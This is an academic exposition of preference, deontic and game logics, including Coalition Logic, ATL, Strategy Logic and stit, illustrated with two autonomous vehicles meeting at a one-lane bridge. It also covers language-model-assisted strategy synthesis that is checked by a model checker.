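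So a's ranking of the four outcomes does not determine its ranking of the two acts. Someone who adopts the best-case rule has decided to risk a crash to cross first, while someone who adopts the worst-case rule has decided against it. The choice of lift is a stance on risk, which the logic can make explicit but cannot choose for us. Van Benthem and Liu take the same view in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, where they accept that "doing what is best" depends on what one stipulates "best" to mean.

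### Other things being equal

The rule that holds b's act fixed is an example of preference *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The phrase has two meanings. Someone who says she prefers red wine to white, other things being equal, may mean that she prefers red in normal circumstances, but not with fish, or that she prefers red whenever certain other facts are the same in both cases.

Van Benthem and colleagues develop this stricter meaning, which they find in von Wright. In their example, a person prefers her raincoat to her umbrella when she has her boots in both cases, and also when she has them in neither. She may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because that comparison also changes whether she has boots.

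To compare worlds with other things equal, we choose a set Γ of sentences to hold fixed. For an agent i, ⟨Γ⟩_i p is true at w if p is true in some world that is strictly better for i than w and agrees with w on every sentence in Γ. If Γ is finite, we can express the same thing with the earlier operators by going through each combination of truth values for the sentences in Γ. Finding a complete axiomatisation for arbitrary infinite sets is still an open problem.

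The new operator gives a short definition of a Nash equilibrium at the bridge:

¬⟨{b goes}⟩_a ⊤ ∧ ¬⟨{a goes}⟩_b ⊤.

The left half means that no outcome with the same act by b is better for a, and the right half is the same with the vehicles exchanged. The formula is true at h2 and h3, the two equilibria found earlier, and false at h1 and h4. If we hold nothing fixed, the left half is true only at h2 and the right half only at h3, so no outcome passes. The equilibria therefore depend on the ceteris paribus clause. (Dominance between acts makes the same kind of comparison across the whole table.)

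### Rankings with reasons

Von Wright distinguished *intrinsic* preferences, which rest on liking alone, from *extrinsic* ones, which rest on a reason. A person may prefer claret to hock because she likes the taste, or because it is better for her health. Logicians represent such reasons by adding a list of criteria to the model, ranked by priority, and deriving the betterness order from it. The better of two worlds is the one that meets the highest-priority criterion on which they differ.

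Three criteria generate a's ranking at the bridge: there is no crash, exactly one vehicle crosses, and a goes. Outcome h2 meets all three, h3 meets the first two, h4 meets only the first, and h1 meets only the last. The order is therefore h2, h3, h4, h1, as before. For b, the third criterion is "b goes" instead. So a and b agree that there should be no crash and that exactly one vehicle should cross, and disagree only about which one.

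Some criteria may have no order of priority between them. Van Benthem and Liu describe *priority graphs*, in which world x is at least as good as y if, for every criterion that y meets and x does not, x meets some criterion of higher priority that y does not. Suppose a road authority shares the two criteria on which the vehicles agree, and ranks "a goes" and "b goes" below those two, with no order of priority between them. Then h2 and h3 are both better than h4, but neither is at least as good as the other.

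Every priority graph generates a reflexive and transitive order, and every such order comes from some priority graph. So we can always find a list of criteria that fits an agent's ranking after the fact, and the fit is weak evidence that the agent ranks outcomes by those criteria.

### Changing a ranking

Van Benthem and Liu treat a change in preference as an operation that turns one betterness order into another. They describe a weak operation, which they call a suggestion, and a strong one, which can represent a command.

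- A suggestion that p removes every preference for a ¬p-world over a p-world and leaves the rest of the order alone.
- A command that p places all p-worlds above all ¬p-worlds and keeps the old order within each group.

If someone suggests that vehicle a wait, a loses its preference for h2 over h3 and h4 but does not gain the reverse preference, so h2 is no longer comparable with either. If a instead accepts a command to wait, its order becomes h3, h4, h2, h1. Every waiting outcome now ranks above every going outcome, so all five rules in the table favour waiting. A command that there be no crash would not change the order, because h1 is already at the bottom.

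We can get the same results by changing the criteria. Putting "a waits" at the top of the priority graph has the effect of the command, and putting it beside the existing graph has the effect of the suggestion. But some changes to the criteria do not correspond to any operation on the order alone, such as deleting the top criterion. In a's list, we can swap "no crash" and "exactly one vehicle crosses" without affecting the ranking. If a then stops caring about its top criterion, the two lists give different results:

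- If the top criterion was "no crash", the remaining list is "exactly one vehicle crosses", then "a goes". The order becomes h2, h3, h1, h4, so a crash is now better than a standstill.
- If it was "exactly one vehicle crosses", the remaining list is "no crash", then "a goes". Now h2 is best, h3 and h4 tie, and the crash is still worst.

Two vehicles with identical preferences can respond differently to the same change, so a designer has reason to record the criteria behind the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

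New information can also change what an agent wants to do while its ranking of outcomes stays the same. If agent a learns that agent b will wait, it can rule out h1 and h3. Going then leads only to h2 and waiting only to h4, so going is better on every lift.

### Compact rankings for computers

A system that helps a customer configure a product may have to rank outcomes that differ in dozens of respects. With thirty yes-or-no features there are more than a billion outcomes, too many to rank one by one. *Conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, avoid this by storing ceteris paribus preferences about one feature at a time. A CP-net has a node for each feature, and arrows lead to that node from the features that preferences about it depend on. Each node has a table that ranks the feature's values for every combination of values of those other features.

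Suppose that a plans a trip with three variables: its route, its speed and its headlights.

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | none | bridge over detour |
| Speed | bridge | slow over fast |
| Speed | detour | fast over slow |
| Headlights | slow | dipped over full |
| Headlights | fast | full over dipped |

To find the best outcome, we start with the variable that depends on no other and follow the arrows, choosing the best value each time. This gives "bridge, slow, dipped". To show that one outcome is better than another, we look for a chain from the first to the second in which each step changes one variable for the worse. For example, "bridge, slow, full" is better than "detour, fast, full", because changing the speed on the bridge from slow to fast makes the outcome worse, and then changing the route to the detour makes it worse again.

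These five rows rank all of the eight outcomes against each other except for one pair, "bridge, fast, dipped" and "detour, fast, full". In the first, agent a has the wrong headlights for its speed, and in the second it takes the worse route. The tables don't determine which fault matters more. The saving grows with the number of variables. If thirty yes-or-no variables each depend on at most two others, 120 rows are enough.

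The original bridge example suits a CP-net less well. Whether a prefers to go depends on what b does, and whether a prefers b to go depends on what a does, so the arrows form a cycle with no variable to start from. The tables still place h2 and h3 above both h4 and h1. But they do not rank a standstill above a crash, because the two outcomes differ in both vehicles' acts, and changing either act alone improves on both outcomes. A designer who stored only these tables would lose the most important comparison for safety.

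### Obligation when the ideal is out of reach

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot express what ought to happen once the ideal is unattainable. Bengt Hansson solved this problem in 1969 by ranking worlds in a betterness order. On his account, O(p | q), read "given q, it ought to be that p", is true if p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. The unconditional Op is true if p is true in all the best worlds of the model. The order may represent a lawgiver's or moral authority's ranking, which need not match the agent's own.

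In one ordering of the bridge outcomes, h2 and h3 are tied at the top, followed by h4 and then h1. Under this ordering, exactly one vehicle ought to cross. Given that this will not happen, only h1 and h4 remain, and h4 is better, so both vehicles ought to wait. The original obligation still holds, and the two obligations are consistent.

An obligation that applies when someone has violated another is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how much trouble these cause for standard deontic logic. His puzzle has four sentences:

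1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to let them know that he is coming.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them this.
4. He stays at home.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g be "he goes" and t be "he tells them". Pigozzi and van der Torre compare three translations of a puzzle of this form into standard deontic logic, and all of them fail:

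- Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, ¬g. By axiom K, Og and O(g → t) give Ot. But ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t, and axiom D rules out having both.
- Og, g → Ot, ¬g → O¬t, ¬g. Here g → Ot follows from ¬g, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
- Og, O(g → t), O(¬g → ¬t), ¬g. Here O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og, because ¬g → ¬t is true in every world where he goes.

With Hansson's operator, the sentences become Og, O(t | g), O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g. They are all true if the man in fact stays at home and the order, from best to worst, is

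g ∧ t, g ∧ ¬t, ¬g ∧ ¬t, ¬g ∧ t.

The best world overall has g, the best g-world has t, and the best ¬g-world has ¬t. The obligations are also independent. Swapping the top two worlds makes only O(t | g) false, swapping the bottom two makes only O(¬t | ¬g) false, and moving ¬g ∧ ¬t to the top makes only Og false. We can derive the order from two criteria, ranked with "he goes" first and "he tells them if and only if he goes" second. Van Benthem and Liu use a similar ranked list for a law that forbids murder but treats a violent murder as worse than a gentle one.

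This does not yet determine what the man should do now. Since he is staying at home, it seems that he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Inferring this from O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g is called *factual detachment*. Inferring Ot from O(t | g) and Og is called *deontic detachment*. We cannot accept both, because then the man ought both to tell them and not to tell them. In Hansson's semantics only the second is valid, so he ought to tell them. This is true of the ideal world, but it is poor advice for someone who is not going.

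A natural remedy is to condition on whatever is already settled. Once it is too late for the man to go, the relevant obligation is O(¬t | ¬g), and he should not tell them. This works well when time separates the violation from what follows, but Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot give a version without that separation. There ought to be no dog. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. There is a dog. The owner could still remove it, so its presence is not settled, yet until he does, he ought to have a sign. The betterness order does not determine which facts to hold fixed, so someone has to decide.

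### Gaps and cycles

One objection is that people often cannot rank two outcomes. Sometimes they could if they learned more or thought harder, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences also describes gaps that may be impossible to resolve. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

Preference logic can accept such gaps, since its axioms do not require any two worlds to be comparable, but some definitions then need more care. For example, after the suggestion that *a* should wait, no outcome is better than h2 or h3, but neither of them is at least as good as all the others. If "best" means "at least as good as all the others", there are no best worlds, and every sentence is trivially obligatory. We avoid this by counting a world as best when no other world is better.

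Cyclic preferences cause a more serious problem. Suppose an agent chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. It prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive. Every box is worse than another, so no box is best on either definition, and Hansson's clause again makes everything obligatory.

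The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that they are irrational, because others can exploit them. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. This *money pump* works only if she is willing to pay something for every preferred exchange, whatever she has already paid. If she notices what is happening and stops, she loses little, even though her preferences are still cyclic.

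Where the cycle comes from matters more than whether anyone can exploit it. The red ball in box 1 is better than the one in box 2, yet both seem equal to the one in box 3. Indifference is therefore not transitive here, which is common when differences are too small to notice. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but a thousand extra grains make a clear difference. Such cases are a serious objection to the claim that people's preferences are transitive. The objection is weaker for a vehicle whose designers derive its ranking from yes-or-no criteria, because a priority graph of such criteria cannot generate a cycle.

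### How much better?

An order also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that a thinks b is equally likely to go or wait. With the original payoffs, going and waiting are both worth 1.5 on average. If we change the value of a crash from 0 to −1,000, going is worth −498.5 and waiting is still worth 1.5. If we instead change the value of crossing first from 3 to 100, going is worth 50. The order of the four outcomes is the same in all three cases, so each lift gives the same result every time. The best-case rule favours going even when a crash is worth −1,000, and the worst-case rule favours waiting even when crossing first is worth 100.

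Someone who thinks that values are comparisons can reply that intensities are comparisons too, but between gambles. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to construct a numerical scale from such preferences. For example, a might prefer a guaranteed standstill to a gamble in which it crosses first with a probability of 99 per cent and crashes otherwise. On such a scale, the step down from a standstill to a crash would then be more than 99 times as large as the step up to crossing first.

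This reply keeps preference as the basic notion, but the agent must now rank gambles as well as outcomes, and the models need probabilities. In 2012, Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein put the numbers directly into the models, with a separate scale for each reason. To evaluate a fire alarm, we compare the most similar world that has one with the most similar world that does not, once on a scale of safety and once on a scale of cost. We can then combine the two scales, so that a large gain in safety can outweigh a small expense.

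## Game logics and what agents can force

A ranking of outcomes describes what vehicle a prefers to happen at the bridge, but the outcome also depends on b. Game logics describe what a can *force*, meaning the results that a has a strategy to secure no matter what b does.

There is a good case that an agent acting among others should first work out what it can guarantee, and use its preferences only to choose among those things. The designer of agent a may know nothing about agent b, whose software may come from another company, contain faults, or change overnight with an update. Any prediction of b's behaviour could therefore be wrong. A guarantee that covers everything b can do does not depend on predicting b, so it holds even if b is reckless, broken or hostile.

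In *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, Pauly (2001) applies this approach to voting and other processes with several stages. He studies what groups can achieve regardless of their preferences, but accepts that predicting what they will do also requires knowing those preferences.

### Effectivity

An *effectivity function* E gives, for each coalition C, the sets of outcomes that C can force. A set X belongs to E(C) if the members of C have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other agents do. When the vehicles meet once, the smallest sets that each coalition can force are:

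- a alone: {h1, h2} by going and {h3, h4} by waiting.
- b alone: {h1, h3} by going and {h2, h4} by waiting.
- a and b together: {h1}, {h2}, {h3} and {h4}.
- the empty coalition: {h1, h2, h3, h4}. This coalition has no members, so it "forces" only what happens whatever anyone does.

A coalition that can force a set can also force every set that contains it. For example, agent a can force "no crash", which is {h2, h3, h4}, because it can force {h3, h4}. But being able to force {h3, h4} only lets agent a rule out h1 and h2, not bring about h3.

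Pauly calls an effectivity function *playable* if it has the following properties, where N is the set of all agents. The first property is part of his definition of an effectivity function.

- Monotonicity: whoever can force X can force any set that includes X.
- Liveness: no coalition can force the empty set, since some outcome must occur.
- Safety: every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
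- N-maximality: unless it is inevitable that the outcome lies outside X, all the agents together can force X.
- Superadditivity: if C can force X, D can force Y, and C and D have no members in common, then C and D together can force the outcomes that X and Y share.

Superadditivity is the principle of cooperation. Since a can force {h3, h4} and b can force {h1, h3}, the two together can force {h3}. A coalition can sometimes force more than this principle implies. Suppose that two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and we distinguish only three outcomes: both hear Bach, both hear Stravinsky, or they go to different concerts. By choosing Bach, each can force "both hear Bach or they go to different concerts". Combining these two powers by superadditivity gives the pair only the same power, but they can force "both hear Bach" by both choosing Bach.

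As in stit theory, a and b cannot force opposite things, because by superadditivity they could then together force the empty set, which is impossible. But there may be results that neither can force or prevent. For example, vehicle a cannot force "exactly one vehicle crosses", and b cannot force the opposite.

### Games built from moves

Rohit Parikh's Game Logic (1985) is an early logic of forcing, adapted from a logic of computer programs. It describes games between two players, often called Angel and Demon, and builds complex games out of simple ones. The formula ⟨γ⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy in the game γ to bring about φ. The operations are:

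- γ ; δ: play γ, then δ.
- γ ∪ δ: Angel chooses which of the two to play.
- γ*: play γ any number of times, with Angel deciding before each round whether to continue.
- φ?: carry on if φ is true. If it is false, Angel loses.
- γᵈ, the *dual* of γ: play γ with the roles exchanged.

Each operation has an axiom that reduces it to simpler games. For example, ⟨γ ; δ⟩φ is equivalent to ⟨γ⟩⟨δ⟩φ, so to win the whole game, Angel must use γ to reach a position from which it can win δ. The axiom for choice makes ⟨γ ∪ δ⟩φ equivalent to ⟨γ⟩φ ∨ ⟨δ⟩φ.

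Suppose the vehicles at the bridge decide one after the other, with a as Angel. Let α be the game "a goes ∪ a waits" and β the game (b goes ∪ b waits)ᵈ, where the dual ᵈ gives the choice to b. If b decides first, a can force exactly one vehicle to go by doing the opposite of b, so ⟨β ; α⟩"exactly one goes" is true. If a decides first, b can copy a, so ⟨α ; β⟩"exactly one goes" is false.

The original encounter at the bridge fits neither order, because the vehicles choose without seeing each other's choice. The axiom for the dual makes ⟨γᵈ⟩φ equivalent to ¬⟨γ⟩¬φ, so whenever one player cannot force a result, the other can force the opposite. This is reasonable when players take turns, but it is false for the vehicles at the bridge.

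### Coalition Logic

Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic, which he presented in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), allows simultaneous choices and any number of agents. Each state of a model has its own effectivity function, and the outcomes are again states. Pauly writes [C]φ for "C can force φ at the next state". Since stit theory uses the same brackets for what an agent does, we can avoid confusion by writing ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ instead. The axioms restate four of the five properties:

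- ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction (liveness).
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⊤ (safety).
- ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩Xφ (N-maximality).
- (⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩Xψ) → ⟨⟨C ∪ D⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common (superadditivity).

Monotonicity becomes a rule: from φ → ψ, infer ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xψ. Together with propositional logic, these principles are sound and complete.

The restriction on superadditivity is essential. Vehicle a can force "a goes" and can force "a waits", but it cannot force both at once, because each requires a different choice. The operator therefore obeys weaker laws than necessity. If p and q are each necessary, then so is "p and q", but an agent who can force p and can force q may be unable to force "p and q".

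Every strategic game yields a playable effectivity function, but when there are infinitely many outcomes, some playable functions do not come from any game. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini show this in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*. Their result corrects Pauly's claim that the playable functions are exactly those that come from strategic games, which would have let logicians use games and effectivity functions interchangeably in proofs. In their counterexample, the outcomes are the natural numbers, and a single player can force every infinite set of numbers but no finite set. The empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This function has all five properties that define playability, but no game produces it. In a game, the smallest set the empty coalition can force is the set of all outcomes that can occur. Here there is no smallest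 set, because the empty coalition can still force a set after one more number is removed from it.

Goranko and colleagues trace the mistake to a step in which a coalition secures a set by having all its members choose it, which fails for the empty coalition. They repair the theorem by requiring that there be a smallest set the empty coalition can force. Equivalently, if all the agents together can force a set X, they can force some particular outcome in X. With this condition, which they call *true playability*, the correspondence with games is exact. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) derives the same result from an earlier theorem by Bezalel Peleg.

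The correction matters little for most applications. When there are finitely many outcomes, as at the bridge, every playable function is truly playable, and the valid formulas of Coalition Logic are the same either way. The correction did affect some theoretical work, such as *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017), which withdraws a claim about Coalition Logic that its conference version had based on Pauly's theorem.

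### Choosing again and again

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) describes what coalitions can force over time, whereas Coalition Logic covers only the next step. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published the standard form of ATL in 2002. ATL's models are *concurrent game structures*, each consisting of a finite set of states, a finite set of agents, the acts available to each agent in each state, a function that gives the next state for every combination of acts, and a list of the basic sentences true in each state.

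Suppose that if two vehicles both wait, they can try again, and that once one is across, the other may follow. This gives a structure with five states.

| State | both go | only a goes | only b goes | neither goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **s0: both waiting** | s4 | s1 | s2 | s0 |
| **s1: only a across** | – | – | s3 | s1 |
| **s2: only b across** | – | s3 | – | s2 |
| **s3: both across** | – | – | – | s3 |
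| **s4: crash** | – | – | – | s4 |

A strategy for an agent assigns an available act to every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. The formulas of ATL contain basic sentences, "not", "and", and three forms of ability:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ: C can force φ to be true at the next state.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ: C can force φ to be true now and always.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ): C can force ψ to become true at some point, with φ true until then.

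The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ means "C can force φ to be true eventually" and is short for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(⊤ U φ). A formula that begins with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is true at a state if the members of C have strategies that guarantee that the resulting path from that state has the required property, whatever strategies the others follow. The larger language ATL* lets temporal operators combine freely after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so it can express "C can force p to be true infinitely often", ⟨⟨C⟩⟩GFp.

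Two equivalences reduce long-term abilities to single steps:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ))

The first means that C can maintain φ if φ is true now and C can move to a state from which it can still maintain φ. These are *fixpoint equations*, in which the set of states we are looking for appears on both sides. Such an equation can have several solutions, and we take the largest for G and the smallest for U.

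### Checking the bridge

The equations give a model-checking algorithm. For any set of states Q, we can find the states from which C can force the next state to be in Q. For G, we start with the states where φ is true and keep deleting those from which C cannot force the next state to be in the remaining set. For U, we start with the states where ψ is true and keep adding φ-states from which C can force the next state into the set. In both cases, we stop when a round changes nothing.

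To check whether a can force "never a crash", we start with s0, s1, s2 and s3. From s0, a can wait, and the next state is then s0 or s2. From the other three states, no act by either vehicle leads to a crash. We therefore delete nothing, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G"no crash" is true at s0. a's strategy is to wait while both vehicles are waiting. For the empty coalition, we delete s0, because both vehicles may go. Only once one vehicle is across is a crash impossible whatever the vehicles do.

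To find the states from which a can force its own crossing, we start with s1 and s3, where a is across. We add s2, because from there a can go and reach s3. We cannot add s0, because if a goes, b may go too and cause a crash, and if a waits, b may also wait, which leaves them in s0. The next round adds nothing, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F"a is across" is true at s1, s2 and s3 but false at s0.

This case also shows why U needs the smallest solution. The set of all four crash-free states satisfies the equation too, since a can stay inside it by waiting at s0. Under this larger solution, a would count as able to get across eventually, even though a might wait forever.

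From s0, a and b can together force both crossings without a crash. To show this, we start with s3. The first round adds s1, from which b can go, and s2, from which a can go. The second round adds s0, because a can go while b waits. The formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩("no crash" U "both are across") is therefore true at s0, and reading the steps in reverse gives a joint strategy in which a goes first, then b.

Agent a cannot force its own crossing from s0, but b alone cannot permanently prevent a from crossing. To stop a from going first, b would have to go, and if a waits, b crosses and leaves the bridge free.

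Every round except the last adds or deletes at least one state, so a model with n states needs at most n + 1 rounds for each ability in the formula. The algorithm also returns a strategy that depends only on the current state, so agents with full information never need to remember earlier states in ATL. Model checking can take far longer for ATL*.

### Naming strategies

When one ability formula occurs inside another, agents can choose new strategies for the inner one. Consider ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F"both are across", which means that a can ensure that a and b always remain able to get both vehicles across. It is true at s0, where a can ensure this by always waiting. But if a always waits, it never gets across, so the inner formula is true only because a could give up that strategy.

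*Strategy Logic* avoids this by treating strategies as named objects. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it in 2007, and Fabio Mogavero and colleagues developed a version for any number of agents. In that version, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (a, x) means that a follows x. The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp becomes ∃x∀y(a, x)(b, y)Fp.

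The quantifiers can also come in other patterns. Let γ_a and γ_b be the temporal goals of the two vehicles. A Nash equilibrium exists if

∃x∃y(a, x)(b, y)[(∃x′(a, x′)γ_a → γ_a) ∧ (∃y′(b, y′)γ_b → γ_b)].

The first part inside the square brackets means that if a could achieve its goal by switching to some strategy x′ while b keeps to y, then a already achieves its goal with x. The second part is the same for b. ATL cannot express this condition, because ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ_a covers every strategy of b, and no ATL formula can fix b's strategy while varying a's. Strategy Logic's greater expressive power makes its model checking harder than ATL's.

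### Goals, payoffs and thresholds

None of these logics ranks outcomes, so we have to add values. The simplest way is to give each agent a *goal*, a temporal formula that is either true or false of a path. But a goal can leave out important differences between outcomes. Suppose that each vehicle's goal is to cross first, and each has the strategy of going immediately. They crash, but by the formula above this is an equilibrium. If a waited instead, b would cross first and a would still miss its goal. The goal does not distinguish a crash from crossing second, although a's payoff is 0 in a crash and 2 if it crosses second.

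We can keep more of the ranking by using several *thresholds*. In the one-off encounter, "a's payoff is at least 1" is true at h2, h3 and h4, so a can force it by waiting. "a's payoff is at least 2" is true only at h2 and h3, and none of a's acts guarantees it. Finding the highest threshold that a can force amounts to using the worst-case lift, so anyone who values acts by what they can force is already taking a stance on risk.

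A third possibility is to put payoffs into the model. Bulling and Goranko, in *How to Be Both Rich and Happy*, attach payoffs to the game that the agents play in each state. Kurzen (2009), in *Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences*, instead adds explicit preferences and acts to a logic of coalitional power, and gives complete axioms for the resulting logic. In Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, goals such as keeping a safe distance have degrees of truth from 0 to 1, and each act uses up part of a limited budget. The value of a coalition's ability is the highest degree of truth the coalition can guarantee for the goal, whatever the other agents do.

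*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) builds on ATL* by adding lower bounds on long-run average payoffs. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ means that C has a single strategy that forces the temporal goal ψ and satisfies every bound in the list Λ. Suppose that an agent can either stay forever where p is true and earn nothing, or move to where p is false and earn 1 at every step. It can force "always p" or an average payoff of 1, but no single strategy forces both.

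In Najib's main example, two robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. They deliver a pallet only if they pick the same bay, and other traffic can block their first attempt. Each bay serves its own production line, which gains 4 from a delivery. Whenever the robots have to enter a recovery state, both lines lose 1, but nothing can block the next attempt from that state. The robots must serve both lines again and again.

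If the traffic always blocks the first attempt and the robots alternate between the bays, they repeat a six-step cycle with two recoveries and one delivery to each line. Each line gains 4 − 2 = 2 per cycle, an average of 1/3 per step. The robots cannot guarantee both lines more than 1/3, because under constant blocking each delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two lines' total, so the two averages add up to at most 2/3. The robots also need to remember which bay they served last, because a strategy that depends only on the current state lets the traffic cut off one of the lines.

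Some guarantees need unlimited memory. For example, suppose a machine gets a payoff of 1 for each step at work and 0 for each step at a checkpoint, which it must keep revisiting forever. If it works for 2 steps between visits, then 4, then 8 and so on, its average payoff approaches 1. With finite memory, it must eventually repeat a fixed cycle that includes the checkpoint, so its average stays below 1, though it can come as close as we like. Najib proves that with a single payoff, finite memory is always enough to guarantee any threshold below the best one.

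Long-run averages are better suited to modelling a fleet that uses the bridge all day than to modelling a single encounter. Changing a finite part of an infinite path does not change its average, so one accident has no effect on the average, however negative its payoff, if traffic later resumes as before. A designer who uses this logic should therefore include "never a crash" in the temporal goal instead of relying on a large negative payoff.

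### Finding strategies automatically

A proof that a strategy exists is of little use to a vehicle without the strategy itself, which may be too complicated to implement or inspect. NatATL, a variant of ATL, allows only *natural strategies*, which are ordered lists of rules whose conditions have a limited total length. For example, agent a can force "never a crash" with the natural strategy "if only b is across, go; otherwise wait". Existing tools search for natural strategies by listing the candidates, whose number grows exponentially with the length limit.

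*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a strategy and a model checker to test it. If the checker rejects the proposal but ordinary ATL shows that some strategy exists, the language model receives an explanation and tries again. The paper introduces a collection of 4,211 problems and tests the method with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

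On 1,411 test problems, the method gave the correct result in 92 per cent of cases. In 41 cases, the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in 72 it produced none although ordinary ATL indicated that one might exist. These figures exclude another 51 problems on which the model's output was cut off or unreadable. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 89 per cent.

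None of these errors led to a false guarantee, since the method accepts only strategies that pass the check. But when the language model finds no strategy, a short one may still exist. An exhaustive search can rule that out. The older tool took 0.8 seconds on a problem with 6 states and ran out of time at 14 states. The new method took about 70 seconds with 6 states, but only about 200 seconds with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents. It can handle larger problems partly because it does not try to rule out every candidate.

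### Expecting the worst of others

The main objection is that forcing assumes the worst of other agents. In the repeated game, a cannot force its own crossing because b might drive at it and cause a crash, even though b also wants to cross and has no reason to do that. If each vehicle does only what is safe whatever the other does, both wait forever, although a short wait by one of them would let both cross.

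*Rational verification* replies by changing the question. Instead of checking what an agent can force, it checks which temporal properties hold when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. Suppose that each vehicle's goal is simply to get across eventually. The possible failures are:

- The vehicles crash. Either of them could have waited in that round and crossed afterwards.
- Both wait forever. Either could have gone while the other waited.
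- One crosses and the other never follows. The second could simply have gone.

In each case, some vehicle that misses its goal could have achieved it by changing only its own strategy, so none of these is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, both vehicles get across without a crash, even though neither can force its own crossing.

This result depends on the agents' goals, since we saw that a crash can be an equilibrium if each vehicle wants to cross first. It also depends on which kind of stability we require. Najib discusses the *core*. A combination of strategies is in the core if no coalition can switch to a joint strategy that makes all its members better off *whatever the other agents do*. This definition again makes a worst-case assumption about the other agents. Suppose that a crosses and b stays behind forever. This combination is in the core, because b has no strategy from the start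 that gets it across whatever a does.

For yes-or-no goals, ATL* can express that the core contains a combination of strategies with a given property. The formula requires that all the agents together can bring about the property with some particular set of winners, and that no coalition of losers can force the goals of all its members. This method doesn't work directly for average payoffs, because a coalition then has to improve on what it receives under the original combination, and Najib's logic can compare payoffs only with fixed thresholds. He suggests using Strategy Logic with payoffs to make this comparison.

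Even when every equilibrium is safe, the vehicles may crash if each plays its part in a different equilibrium, as in the single encounter. Vehicle a can prevent a crash by waiting, but if b also waits, neither gets across. For both safety and progress, the vehicles need a way to settle who goes first, such as a social law that gives one of them priority.

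## Doing and being able to do

A game logic can express that vehicle a was able to rule out a crash. An accident investigator will also ask whether a did rule it out, which depends on the choice a made. Stit theory has formulas for both ability and action, so it can express what the main game logics can, and more. This extra expressive power can make automated reasoning much harder, or even impossible.

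### Ability as possible doing

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *From Coalition Logic to STIT*, translate every formula of Coalition Logic into stit. "The coalition can force it next" becomes "possibly, the coalition sees to it that next". The rules are:

- A basic sentence p becomes □p. In stit, p may be true on one history through a moment and false on another, but a state in a game model leaves no such room.
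- "Not" and "or" stay as they are.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ becomes ◇[C]Xφ′, where φ′ is the translation of φ.

For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X"no crash" becomes ◇[a]X□"no crash". This is true at the bridge because there is some history in which agent a waits, and by waiting it guarantees that no crash happens next.

The stit models must meet two extra conditions. Time must be discrete, so that there is a next moment, and the choices of all the agents together must determine which moment that is. The earlier icy road example violates the second condition. We can fix this by adding an agent called "nature" that chooses whether agent a crosses or slides off.

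In the translation, X has to come directly after [C]. Suppose that a can drive onto the bridge but cannot stay there, written ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(p ∧ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp) with p for "a is on the bridge". Without X, a would have to see to p while being unable to see to p, which is a contradiction. Putting X before [C] fails too. ◇X[a]"crash" and ◇X[b]"no crash" are both true when the vehicles choose, since one moment later a crash is settled on h1 and its absence is settled on h3. By superadditivity, a and b together could then force a crash and no crash at once.

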